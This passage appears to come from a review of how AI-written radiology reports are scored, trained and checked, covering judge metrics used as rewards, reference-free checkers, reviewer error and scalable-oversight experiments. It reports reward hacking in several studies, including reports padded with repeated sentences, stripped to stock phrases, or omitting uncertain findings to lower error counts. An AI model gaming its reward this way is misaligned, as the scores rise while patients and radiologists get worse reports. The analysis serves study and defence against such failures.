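Most of the CT models that Corbière and colleagues tested made more significant errors than a fixed normal report, so developers have good reason to train their generators further. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next word of a radiologist's report, and it may penalize a wrong "no" little more than a harmless change of wording. A judge's score is closer to what developers want, and a computer can calculate it for hundreds of thousands of drafts. Several teams have therefore used such scores as a reward, the number a model is trained to increase. The risk is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the reports do not improve.

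### From a score to a reward

Preference training uses pairs of reports. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, had the generator CheXagent write four reports for each of 80,000 chest X-ray studies. A judge scored each report against the radiologist's, and the team kept the best and the worst as a pair. Their baseline training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

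loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the probabilities of the model writing the better and the worse report, and π₀ gives the corresponding probabilities for the model before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss falls as training makes the better report more likely and the worse one less likely.

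Reinforcement learning needs no stored pairs. The current model writes a group of reports for one X-ray, the judge scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant, in which the size of the update depends on each report's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

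Scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do scores of 0.59, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61. A trivial quirk in the judge can therefore affect training as strongly as a real difference in quality.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

Kendall's tau measures a judge's performance on existing reports. Few of these repeat every sentence or abandon grammar, so the scores a judge would give such texts hardly affect its tau. Training a generator on the judge's score changes which reports the judge scores. Features that raise the score become more common, whether they improve the content or exploit a weakness in the judge, and the next round of training starts from the changed generator.

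Training can greatly amplify a small length bias. When GREEN chose the pairs for CheXagent, the better and worse reports differed in average length by 6.9%. After DPO, with the settings that gave the highest GREEN score, the model's reports were 151% longer than before.

### GREEN and repeated sentences

GREEN divides the number of matched findings by the number of matched findings plus significant errors, so each extra match raises the score of any report with a significant error. Candidate B, which wrongly rules out the 75-year-old patient's pneumothorax, has two matches and one error, for a score of 0.67. If it repeated its two matched findings, the effusion and the calcification, and GREEN counted each repetition, it would score 4/5, or 0.80.

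Corbière and colleagues tested this on the ReXVal candidates. Writing each report twice raised its GREEN score by 0.08 on average. The score would have stayed the same if repetition had doubled the errors as well as the matches. It probably rose because a second copy adds matches but cannot add omissions, since a finding can only be missing once.

CheXagent's reports grew from an average of 55.8 words to 140.2, although the radiologists' own averaged 58.4. Hein and colleagues found that most of the added text was repetition. They proposed a length-controlled score:

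LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(L, 1)

L is the candidate's length in words divided by the reference's. Repeating the two correct sentences lengthens candidate B from 13 words to 20. The reference has 13 words, so L is 1.54 and candidate B's LC-GREEN is 0.80/1.54, or 0.52. That is below the 0.67 it had without the repetition, so repeating correct sentences no longer raises the score.

The correction also penalises accurate reports for being wordy. Candidate A, which describes the emergency correctly, has 20 words too. Its GREEN score of 1.0 becomes 0.65, just below B's 0.67, so LC-GREEN would rank B, the dangerous report, first. This is most likely when the reference report is very short.

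The team didn't have the computing power to choose new pairs with LC-GREEN, so they used it only to select the training settings. This reduced CheXagent's DPO reports to 68.7 words, which was still 1.23 times their original length. The newer CheXagent-2's reports grew from 46.8 words to 60.9 with the GREEN-selected settings, but this brought them close to the radiologists' average, so a longer report isn't always a sign of reward hacking.

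With the length-controlled settings, CheXagent's GREEN score on test X-rays rose from 0.249 to 0.325, and its LC-GREEN score rose from 0.218 to 0.263. Its average CheXbert score, which was not used in training, rose from 47.9 to 51.4 out of 100, so some of the gain was probably real. The CheXbert score rose further, to 53.7, when the pairs were chosen with BERTScore instead of GREEN, even though GREEN agrees better with radiologists on ReXVal. For CheXagent-2, choosing the pairs with GREEN worked better.

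One radiologist checked and colour-coded the reports for only three selected cases. In one, CheXagent-2 had wrongly reported clear lungs and missed small effusions on both sides, and the version trained on GREEN's preferences corrected both errors. Three cases are too few to show how often training helped or did harm.

### RadGraph F1 and very short reports

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator, RadVLM, on four rewards, using GRPO with eight reports per X-ray. One reward, GLEU, is a word-matching score similar to BLEU. The scores in the table are out of 100.

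| Reward | Average length (characters) | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 53.3 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 48.8 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 61.6 |
| GLEU | 209 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 59.2 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 59.2 |

Training on RadGraph F1 more than halved the length of the reports and made every other measure worse. Even RadGraph F1 itself rose less than it did with any other reward. This comparison may be slightly unfair, because training used a "complete" version of the metric and the reported scores used a "partial" one.

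Shorter reports can score higher because of how RadGraph F1 is calculated. It is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of items in the reference and candidate reports, so adding an item raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. Suppose each report has 30 items and six match, for a score of 12/60, or 0.20. Deleting 15 of the candidate's items, only one of which matches, raises the score to 10/45, or 0.22.

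Stock phrases such as "no pleural effusion" match the reference word for word much more often than an exact description of an abnormality, with its side, size and position, so the easy way to raise the score is to keep the stock phrases and drop the detail. Ninety-three characters is about the length of "The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax." Consistent with this, a version of the CheXbert score that weights rare and common conditions equally fell from 30.5 to 18.4.

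### RadGraph F1 and strings of medical terms

Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, describe a different weakness, which is that RadGraph F1 can score an incoherent string above a fluent, accurate report. In their example, the reference report describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart size and intact bones. A fluent candidate with the same findings scores 0.50, while a string that begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" scores 0.75.

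RadGraph F1 doesn't measure grammar, and the string reuses terms from the reference, such as "heart size" and "bony structures". The fluent report uses "cardiac silhouette" and "osseous", which mean much the same but don't match. BLEU correctly ranks the fluent report (0.167) above the string (0.029) because it measures matching sequences of words.

The example shows that the exploit exists, but not that a model would learn it in training. Guo and colleagues do not attribute the string to a trained model. When they trained on RadGraph F1, the score on another measure, the label-matching CheXpert F1, rose slightly, from 0.474 to 0.480. Their method may have prevented a collapse, since it regularly resets the model to the version that scored best on separate validation reports. Training directly on CheXpert F1 failed early every time. They attribute this to the score varying widely between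 reports on the same image, which makes the updates erratic.

The preferred reward in this study was BLEU-4, which raised CheXpert F1 to 0.506. No radiologists reviewed its reports or those in the RadVLM comparison, so the evidence for both the failures and the gains comes from other metrics.

### Rewards that improved other measures

BLEU has one of the lowest taus in this field, yet BLEU-4 and the similar GLEU both worked well as rewards. One reason may be that it is hard to match sequences of words without writing complete sentences of about the right length. Guo and colleagues also found that before training, BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1, which is based on clinical labels, agreed 76% of the time on whether a report was above or below its group's average. BLEU-4 therefore usually pushed the model in the same direction as CheXpert F1 would have.

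A gain on several metrics is still weak evidence of better reports, because the metrics all compare the text with the same reference. A generator that only learns a hospital's phrasing can improve on most of them at once. Gundersen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, with RadCliQ as the reward. Its score on RadGraph F1, which is part of RadCliQ, doubled to 22.5, passing the 19.0 that RadVLM scored before reinforcement learning. On GREEN, which was not part of the reward, Qwen3-VL scored 25.8, below RadVLM's 29.1. Judged by RadGraph F1 alone, Qwen3-VL would have seemed the better radiology model.

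Some teams reward several scores together, so that a trick that raises one may lower another. *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) combined BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and GREEN. On MIMIC-CXR, RaTEScore, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.584 to 0.607. On CheXpert Plus, however, all three rewarded scores rose while CheXbert similarity fell from 0.448 to 0.418.

Ranjit and colleagues present their model's high CRIMSON scores as independent confirmation that reinforcement learning improved its reports. They have no CRIMSON score from before that training, so the scores show only that the finished model compares well with other teams' models. No radiologists reviewed the model's reports.

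The order in which rewards enter training may also matter. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), a reward based only on a clinical F1 score gave an F1 of 0.514 but a BLEU-4 of 0.046. Adding BLEU-2 in a second phase raised BLEU-4 to 0.097, with F1 at 0.516. Mixing both rewards from the start gave a BLEU-4 of 0.081 and an F1 of 0.510. F1 barely differed, so the main benefit was more conventional wording, and the evidence for it again comes only from metrics.

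### Error counts as rewards

A reward based only on errors gives no credit for extra correct statements. In the repetition test by Corbière and colleagues, duplicating the text of each report changed RadMatch's average error count by only 0.02, because both copies of a finding match the same finding in the reference. Adding three vague statements about abnormalities added 2.33 errors per report.

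Error counts can reward a model for leaving out uncertain findings. Suppose a model estimates that a finding is present with probability p. Reporting it adds 1 − p errors on average and leaving it out adds p, so reporting it gives the lower expected count only if p is above one half. A doctor would want to know about a 30% chance of a pneumothorax, but leaving it out adds fewer errors on average.

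Hedging doesn't help under RadMatch's rules, which count "possible pneumothorax" as an error if the reference either mentions no pneumothorax or states one firmly. This is a prediction from the rules, since the repetition test used fixed reports and did not train a model on RadMatch.

In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a report generator, UniRG-CXR, using an LLM judge's error count. They first trained it on a weighted mix of BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. In a second stage, they added the reward 1/(errors + 1), using the error count from CheXprompt, the GPT-4 judge. They also penalised the model for moving too far from the first-stage version, to limit over-optimisation of the judge's score.

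This formula gives the most credit for removing the last error. Going from one error to none raises the reward from 0.5 to 1, while going from three to two raises it only from 0.25 to 0.33. During training, the number of errors CheXprompt found fell steadily with this reward and hardly changed without it. This shows that the training improved the score it targeted, but not whether CheXprompt judged the reports correctly.

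### What doctors found

Liu and colleagues come closest to a proper test of training on an LLM judge. Four board-certified radiologists viewed the X-rays while assessing reports from UniRG-CXR and three other models, so they could catch errors that a comparison with the original report would miss.

| Model | Overall rating (1 to 5) | All errors per report | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
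|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 2.49 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.11 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.33 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

UniRG-CXR did best on every measure, although its lead over GPT-5 in total errors was small. Its low number of false findings is good evidence that training on the judge did not ruin the reports. But the radiologists did not assess a version of UniRG-CXR from before reinforcement learning, so its better results could have come from its other training.

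Rule-based rewards avoid an LLM judge altogether, but developers can still reward the wrong thing. For Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026), in *DobicVLM*, the reward had four parts:

- 0.30 for using the four required headings
- 0.30 for mentioning the anatomical terms on a checklist
- 0.35 for overlap between the candidate's impression and the reference's
- 0.05 for an acceptable length

The checklist gives credit for a term such as "cardiac silhouette" whether or not the statement about it is true. A fixed template with the right headings, all the terms and a suitable length would earn 0.65 for every patient.

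Two radiologists and two other doctors then rated reports on 69 X-rays without knowing which model had written them. DobicVLM's acceptance rate for the accuracy of the impression was 27.2%, compared with 26.3% for MedGemma, the model it started from. DobicVLM had lower acceptance rates than MedGemma for completeness (60.2% vs. 62.7%), despite the checklist, and for avoiding invented findings (65.1% vs. 68.8%).

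Appropriate referrals fell the most, from 48.3% to 30.9%. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that the overlap reward, which scored only the impression, did little to encourage separate recommendations. DobicVLM also had ordinary training on about 1,000 reports before reinforcement learning, so the reward may not account for all of these changes.

As of December 2026, no published report generator appears to have been trained on *CRIMSON*'s score, with or without a radiologists' review. Its severity weights would reward a generator more for getting urgent findings right, but would not reward it for mentioning a normal finding, even one that answers the doctor's question.

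## Checking AI-written reports in hospitals, where no correct report exists

Judges such as GREEN, CRIMSON and RadMatch need a reference report. A hospital that drafts its reports with AI has no such report for a new patient, so it can't use these judges before a doctor acts on the draft. It could use them later with the signed report as the reference, but the signed report is usually an edited copy of the draft, and any error the radiologist overlooked will be in both.

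The hospital needs reference-free checking, which means looking for errors in the draft's text, comparing the draft with the image, or having a radiologist read the scan again. Checking the text alone takes few resources, but it can reveal only some kinds of error.

| Error in the draft | Can a checker find it from the text alone? |
|---|---|
| A fracture in the findings section, "no fracture" in the impression | Yes, although only the image shows which is right |
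| "Left" effusion in the findings section, "right" in the impression | Yes, with the same limitation |
| A nodule in the findings section but not in the impression | Yes |
| The same wrong side throughout | No |
| An invented pneumonia, described consistently | No |
| An effusion missing from the whole report | No |

Candidate B reports no pneumothorax, but the 75-year-old patient has one. The report would still pass any text-only check, because its three sentences don't contradict each other and read like an ordinary report. A checker would have to look at the X-ray to find the error.

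### Contradictions and slips in the text

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only checking on 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. A junior radiologist had drafted each report and a senior one had reviewed it. Two senior radiologists then read all the reports without the images and found at least one error in 4.6% of them.

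They used five categories: omissions, contradictions, confusion of left and right, wrong or misspelled words, and other slips such as "5 cm" for "5 mm". "Omission" here covers only mismatches between the two parts of a report, such as a nodule that appears in one but not the other. The study did not count findings missing from the whole report, because nobody looked at the images.

The team compared five language models on 10,000 of the reports, chose Alibaba's Qwen3 and ran it on the full set. Qwen3 flagged about 99% of the reports that contained an error, and nine out of ten of its flags were right. Since fewer than one report in twenty had an error, this means Qwen3 very rarely flagged a correct one. GPT-5.1 raised far more false alarms on ReEvalMed, but it had to judge whether each difference mattered to the patient, while Qwen3 only had to detect an error in the text. Wang and colleagues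 did not grade the errors by severity.

Qwen3 did worst on contradictions between the description and the conclusion, where a quarter of its labels were wrong. At a second hospital, with 44,839 reports, its average detection rate across the categories was 94%, compared with 98% at the first.

The team also gave 300 of the faulty reports, containing 335 errors, to three other radiologists.

| Checker | Errors found and put in the right category | Average time per report |
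|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 96% | 5.8 seconds |
| Radiologist with 10 years' experience | 67% | 55.8 seconds |
| Radiologist with 6 years' experience | 53% | 61.2 seconds |
| Radiologist with 3 years' experience | 45% | 67.8 seconds |

The gap is large, but the scoring probably exaggerates it. A radiologist who spotted an error but put it in the wrong category got no credit. Every report contained an error, so the comparison could not penalise false alarms. The radiologists also worked without the images, which they would normally have. Even so, Qwen3 was clearly good at a tedious task that people do badly. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it costs less than half a cent per report.

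### RadCLARE in routine use

Pan, Lou and colleagues (*RadCLARE*, 2025) put a text checker into daily use at Union Hospital in Wuhan. RadCLARE combines a relatively small language model with rules about which terms belong together, so it can flag, for example, a mention of a prostate in a woman's report. It runs when a radiologist submits a report and shows a pop-up warning within seconds if it finds an error. One author works for a healthcare software company.

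In a test on 1,000 reports, RadCLARE found 86% (437 of 506) of the errors radiologists had marked. It did worst on left-right confusion, finding 27 of 35 errors.

The team then compared 571,264 reports from the year before RadCLARE's introduction with 873,030 from the 16 months after. The error rate fell from 4.19% to 0.85%. Nearly all the improvement was in spelling, where the rate fell from 4.13% to 0.87%. Reports that confused left and right, a far more dangerous error, fell from about six in 10,000 to two.

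These rates are hard to interpret. Nobody could have marked 1.4 million reports by hand, so the counts presumably come from RadCLARE. If so, the fall shows that radiologists corrected what RadCLARE flagged, and errors it cannot detect are missing from both figures. The rates also don't match the results of the smaller test. Its 1,000 reports came from the earlier period and had about 506 errors, while a rate of 4.19% would mean only about 42 faulty reports. Pan and colleagues describe the sample as random, but it seems to have contained far more errors than usual.

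Both studies checked reports that people had written. Typing mistakes are common in such reports but should be rare in text from a language model, whose more serious errors are fluent statements that don't fit the image. A text checker could still find faults in some AI drafts. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), three chest radiologists rated reports from five generators without knowing which were AI-written. The paper gives examples of incomplete sentences from MedGemma and of comparisons with earlier scans that MAIRA-2 added. A checker would need the patient's records to know whether there had been an earlier scan.

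### Programs that look at the image

To detect a finding that is missing from the entire report, a checker needs its own evidence of what the image shows. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a trial of commercial software on 25,104 chest X-rays from two institutions. After a radiologist authorised each report, the software examined the image and looked for abnormalities that the report did not mention.

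The software found clinically relevant misses, including lung nodules and pneumothoraces, in about 0.1% of the X-rays, or roughly 25 patients. No text-only checker could have found them. But the software also flagged many discrepancies that did not matter, and an external radiologist had to review every one it raised.

Some of those false alarms may come from misreading the report instead of the image. A checker has to recognise that "no evidence of consolidation, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" denies three conditions, and that "possible effusion" expresses uncertainty. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, studied this step separately. In their system, RAD-LINTER, an image classifier scores each of nine conditions, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. It should flag a high score for a condition that the report denies,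 hedges or leaves out, and a low score for one that the report asserts.

The researchers tested RAD-LINTER on groups of four report-score pairs. For example, if one report contains "no atelectasis" and another contains "atelectasis is present", they pair each report with a high and a low atelectasis score from other patients. The report and score agree in two of the pairs and conflict in the other two, so a checker that ignored either the reports or the scores would be right only half the time.

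On 131 such groups, RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that used keywords and rules about negation. The same language model without special training was right about half the time. RAD-LINTER outperformed the rule-based program mostly on uncertain wording and on conditions reported as present. The rule-based program did about as well on conditions reported as absent or not mentioned.

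The test treats the classifier's scores as the truth, so the 98.5% is not the share of clinical errors that RAD-LINTER would catch. If the classifier gave a low score to a real pneumothorax, the test would count it as correct to flag the report that mentioned it.

Cheng and colleagues adopted this design after an earlier test failed. They had inserted errors into reports and found that a model could score well from the report alone. Artificial errors can evidently leave traces in the wording, so a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a judge given the image actually uses it.

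### How RadRef scores a report against an X-ray

RadRef, the judge that Schwartz and colleagues released in November 2026, gives the whole draft report a score without a correct report to compare it with. It needs the X-ray, the draft and the reason for the scan.

RadRef first estimates the probability that each of 69 findings is present. For each finding, the medical model MedGemma answers two opposite questions, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is the chest free of pneumothorax?", and RadRef combines the answers. A model that tends to answer yes to everything will answer yes to both, which gives a probability near one half instead of a confident mistake. A second model, RadVLM, describes the image five times without being asked about particular findings. If a pneumothorax appears in four of the five descriptions, RadRef raises its probability to at least 0.8.

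Another language model then sorts the draft's statements into findings it asserts, findings it denies and findings it doesn't mention. If I is the estimated probability of a finding, the draft earns

- I − 0.75 for asserting it
- 0.25 − I for denying it
- 0 for not mentioning it

RadRef gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the scan and to those to which the image models assign high confidence. It then adds up the results and divides by the highest total a report on that image could receive before a final adjustment for uncertainty.

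The table shows the unweighted scores three drafts would get for the 75-year-old patient's pneumothorax if the image models recognised it (I = 0.9) and if they missed it (I = 0.1).

| Draft | Models recognise the pneumothorax | Models miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A, which describes it | 0.15 | −0.65 |
| A draft that doesn't mention it | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate B, which denies it | −0.65 | 0.15 |

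If the models detect the pneumothorax, RadRef ranks the three drafts sensibly. Unlike CRIMSON, it scores a false denial lower than an omission. An omission has no direct penalty, but the draft misses out on the 0.15 it could have earned. RadRef also gives credit for correct statements that something is normal or absent, so a draft that correctly rules out a pneumothorax after a lung biopsy would earn a good deal of credit.

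Like an error count, this scoring can give a draft a higher score for leaving out uncertain findings. If the probability of a pneumothorax is 0.5, a draft loses 0.25 whether it asserts or denies one, so the best-scoring draft would not mention it.

### Does it catch omissions?

Schwartz and colleagues compared RadRef with the six radiologists' error counts on ReXVal, using only pairs of reports on the same X-ray. The figures below are the percentage of pairs that each judge ordered correctly, excluding pairs it scored the same. Guessing would give 50%.

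| Judge | Omissions | False findings | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadRef | 70.2% | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| GREEN | 68.5% | 71.4% | 73.9% |
| CRIMSON | 68.7% | 77.7% | 76.9% |
| RadFact | 55.8% | 76.9% | 72.6% |

RadRef did about as well on omissions as judges that were given the radiologist's report. This is a good result, since judges in other tasks usually benefit from a correct answer to compare with. RadRef was weaker on false findings, although a separate count of assertions that clearly conflict with the image ranked 86.7% of the untied pairs correctly.

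RadRef's combined figure of 73.1% leaves out ties, which makes RadRef look better than it is. It gave different scores in only 61.8% of the pairs, and counting each tie as a coin toss lowers the combined figure to 64.3%. A hospital using RadRef to choose between two drafts would get no help in more than a third of cases.

The team also tested RadRef on AI drafts. Two radiologists marked 100 generated reports and the 100 original reports for the same X-rays. When RadRef ranked the two reports on each image, its rankings correlated with the radiologists' omission counts at a tau of 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the two radiologists. So RadRef detects omissions in AI drafts, though less reliably than a second radiologist, and even the radiologists often disagreed. Its list of findings doesn't cover wrong locations or wrong severity, and the team did not evaluate it on those errors.

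### When the checker has the same blind spot

In the right-hand column of the pneumothorax table, the image models miss the pneumothorax, and RadRef gives the dangerous draft the highest score. This would be rare if the checker's mistakes were independent of the generator's. Suppose the generator and the checker each miss 20% of small pneumothoraces. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of them. If they tend to miss the same ones, up to 20% could go unnoticed, and at 20% the checker would catch none of the pneumothoraces the generator missed.

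There are good reasons to expect report generators and the systems that check them to make some of the same errors. Medical image models learn from a few public collections, and faint abnormalities are hard for all of them to detect. MedGemma, which supplies most of RadRef's image evidence, also generates reports. A hospital that drafted its reports with MedGemma and checked them with RadRef would largely be relying on the same model for both tasks.

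The results on ReXVal can't show how often this happens, because radiologists wrote all of its candidate reports. An overall correlation, such as the 0.295 on AI drafts, can't show it either. A direct test would list the findings that radiologists see on an image, then count how many the generator and the checker both miss. RadRef's results depend on the model that analyzes the image. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced MedGemma with another medical model, Lingshu, the share of pairs in the right order fell from 73.1% to 68.6%.

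A checker from a different developer, trained on different scans, should make fewer of the same mistakes as the generator. A radiologist should make fewer still, and hospitals currently rely on radiologists to check every draft before signing it.

### What radiologists find when they read the scans again

*MRI2Rep* (2026) tested a system that writes liver MRI reports. Two radiologists scored a mix of 40 AI reports and 60 original reports against the scans alone. One found 75% of the AI reports and 95% of the originals acceptable, and the other found 70% and 100%.

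An LLM judge running on Claude 3.5 accepted only 61.8% of the AI reports. *MRI2Rep* presents this strictness as a desirable bias and as part of the evidence for the judge's reliability. But an acceptance rate shows only how many reports a judge accepts. The judge could reject more reports than the radiologists did and still accept some that they considered unsafe.

Neither radiologist edited the reports, so the study shows only how good the raw drafts were. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a radiologist works from a draft, with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. The team had developed the generator they tested. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited an AI draft and another wrote a report without it. A senior radiologist then revised the reports before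 anyone used them for treatment.

| Measure | Without a draft | With a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Expert agreement with the report (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Time per report | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds |

The drafts helped even though most were worse than what the junior radiologists wrote alone. At least three of the expert evaluators preferred the unedited AI report in 30.4% of cases, and the edited one in 54.3%. The quality scores also varied less with a draft (a standard deviation of 0.50 instead of 0.80), which suggests fewer very poor reports. However, these figures don't show whether the juniors left any of the AI's dangerous errors in place.

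### The December 2026 results for First Read

A much larger set of results is available for Aidoc's drafting software, First Read, which Aidoc (2026) describes as an extension of its existing image-reading model. The results cover CT as well as chest X-rays. They come from the company, which calls them preliminary, and Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) published them on December 4.

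Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 reports without knowing which ones a colleague had written with First Read's help. They used a version of RADPEER, a standard scale on which one radiologist grades another's reading of a scan.

| Result of the review | X-ray, without First Read | X-ray, with First Read | CT, without First Read | CT, with First Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
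| Discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.8% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 2.4% |

Aidoc describes the difference as 31% fewer important discrepancies on chest X-rays and 45% fewer on CT. That is 15 fewer per thousand X-ray reports and 20 fewer per thousand CT reports, which would be a considerable benefit for a busy hospital if First Read caused it. But unless the hospitals assigned the software at random, some of the difference could come from easier scans or more careful radiologists in the First Read group.

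Reviewers may also have had different standards for what is clinically important, as pairs of radiologists did when they marked the same CT reports for Corbière and colleagues. Because the reviewers didn't know which reports were written with First Read, these differences should have affected both groups about equally.

Another radiologist found an important discrepancy in more than 4% of ordinary reports written without First Read. The double-reading software found relevant misses in only about 0.1% of chest X-rays, but it checked only for abnormalities missing from the report, while a reviewer can also object to a diagnosis or a judgement of severity. The error rate found in human reports therefore depends on who looks for errors and what they count. Judges such as GREEN and RadMatch treat all of these reports as correct.

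### Errors that reviewers leave in the draft

A radiologist who reads a draft before forming an opinion may adopt its mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for signs of cancer with suggested ratings from an AI. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was correct, but in only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 82.3% and 45.5% of cases, respectively.

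Part of this gap may be due to correct suggestions helping the radiologists, since neither figure is for unaided reading. But the same paper cites an earlier study in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it. It also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person, so the problem is not limited to trust in computers. A second radiologist who sees the first one's report could be misled in the same way. Reading the scan before seeing that report would make the check more independent.

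The mammogram study used single ratings, but a full draft gives a reviewer much more to check. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial outside radiology that used whole documents. Doctors in a children's emergency department reviewed 58 AI-drafted summaries. The errors in the summaries were the model's own rather than planted.

| Error in the AI's draft | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in |
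|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the patient's record | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

The doctors were good at removing invented statements but poor at noticing wrong phrases that sounded plausible. None of the errors left in the final records was seriously harmful, but the trial was small. Errors in a radiology draft such as "left" for "right" or "small" for "large" are probably closer to the wrong abbreviations than to the invented statements, because only one word is wrong and the sentence still reads normally.

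### How drafts can reduce errors while reviewers miss them

These results don't contradict Aidoc's. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain a significant error and that radiologists leave a quarter of those errors in. Suppose too that they make a significant error of their own in 0.9% of the other reports. The share of final reports with an error is then

0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.009 = 0.033

This is 3.3%, the same as in the First Read group for chest X-rays, and well below the 4.8% without it. The hospital's reports would be better overall, but the radiologists would have missed one in four of the bad drafts, and about three-quarters of the remaining errors would have started with the AI.

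A hospital that looked only at its final error rate would not notice this. If a new version of the generator made errors in 20% of drafts and the radiologists were no more careful, the final error rate would rise to about 5.7%, higher than with no drafts. The hospital therefore needs to know how often its reviewers catch a bad draft, as well as the final error rate.

Counting edits won't provide this. The doctors in the discharge trial changed 48 of the 58 drafts and still left most of the wrong abbreviations in. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find errors that appear in both. In radiology, someone would also have to read a sample of the scans without seeing the draft, because neither text shows an omission that the reviewer accepted. A hospital could also plant known errors in practice drafts, as Dratsch and colleagues did with ratings, and count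 how many its radiologists correct.

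## Experiments in which AI judges oversee other models

A hospital that doubts an AI-drafted radiology report can ask another radiologist to read the scan. Scalable oversight has to work on tasks where no such expert exists, but researchers can only test it on tasks with known answers, which they hide from the overseer.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed one such design in 2021. Researchers call it sandwiching because the model's ability in a subject lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers from the model, and the experts then check the results. If the experts find mistakes, the researchers change the method and the non-experts try again, still without expert help.

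*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest method, letting people chat with the model, on hard exam questions and questions about long texts. According to a summary in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone.

The trial of AI drafts at three Chinese hospitals had a similar design, with junior radiologists editing the drafts and experts rating the results. But the juniors mostly wrote better reports than the model, so the trial didn't test overseers who knew less than the model.

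Multiple-choice exam questions like these can't show whether sandwiching catches omissions or misjudged severity, because an answer can't leave anything out and all wrong answers count the same. Testing for these errors would require non-experts to produce whole reports and experts to mark what was missing and how much it mattered. The non-experts would also need to know what to ask the model, since someone who has never heard of a mediastinal shift won't ask whether there is one.

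### AI critics

A critic is a model that describes the faults in another model's work for a person or judge to consider. In early experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022), critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

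In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained critic models to review computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Human reviewers working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

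A critic can correctly reject an answer for the wrong reason, just as a radiology judge can report the right number of errors but name the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues tested for this using solutions whose errors experts had described. Each model had to classify a solution, or a single sentence of one, as correct or flawed and explain any error. Another language model then compared each explanation with the expert's. The table gives the best model's result in three fields. An F1 of 1 would mean that every classification was right.

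| Material | Verdict (F1), best model | Verdict (F1), experts | Error named, best model | Error named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| US law, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |

The model's large lead on the exam questions is less impressive than it looks, because the expert figure comes from one clinician, who may score far below the profession as a whole. The expert figure for surgery is a majority vote of three.

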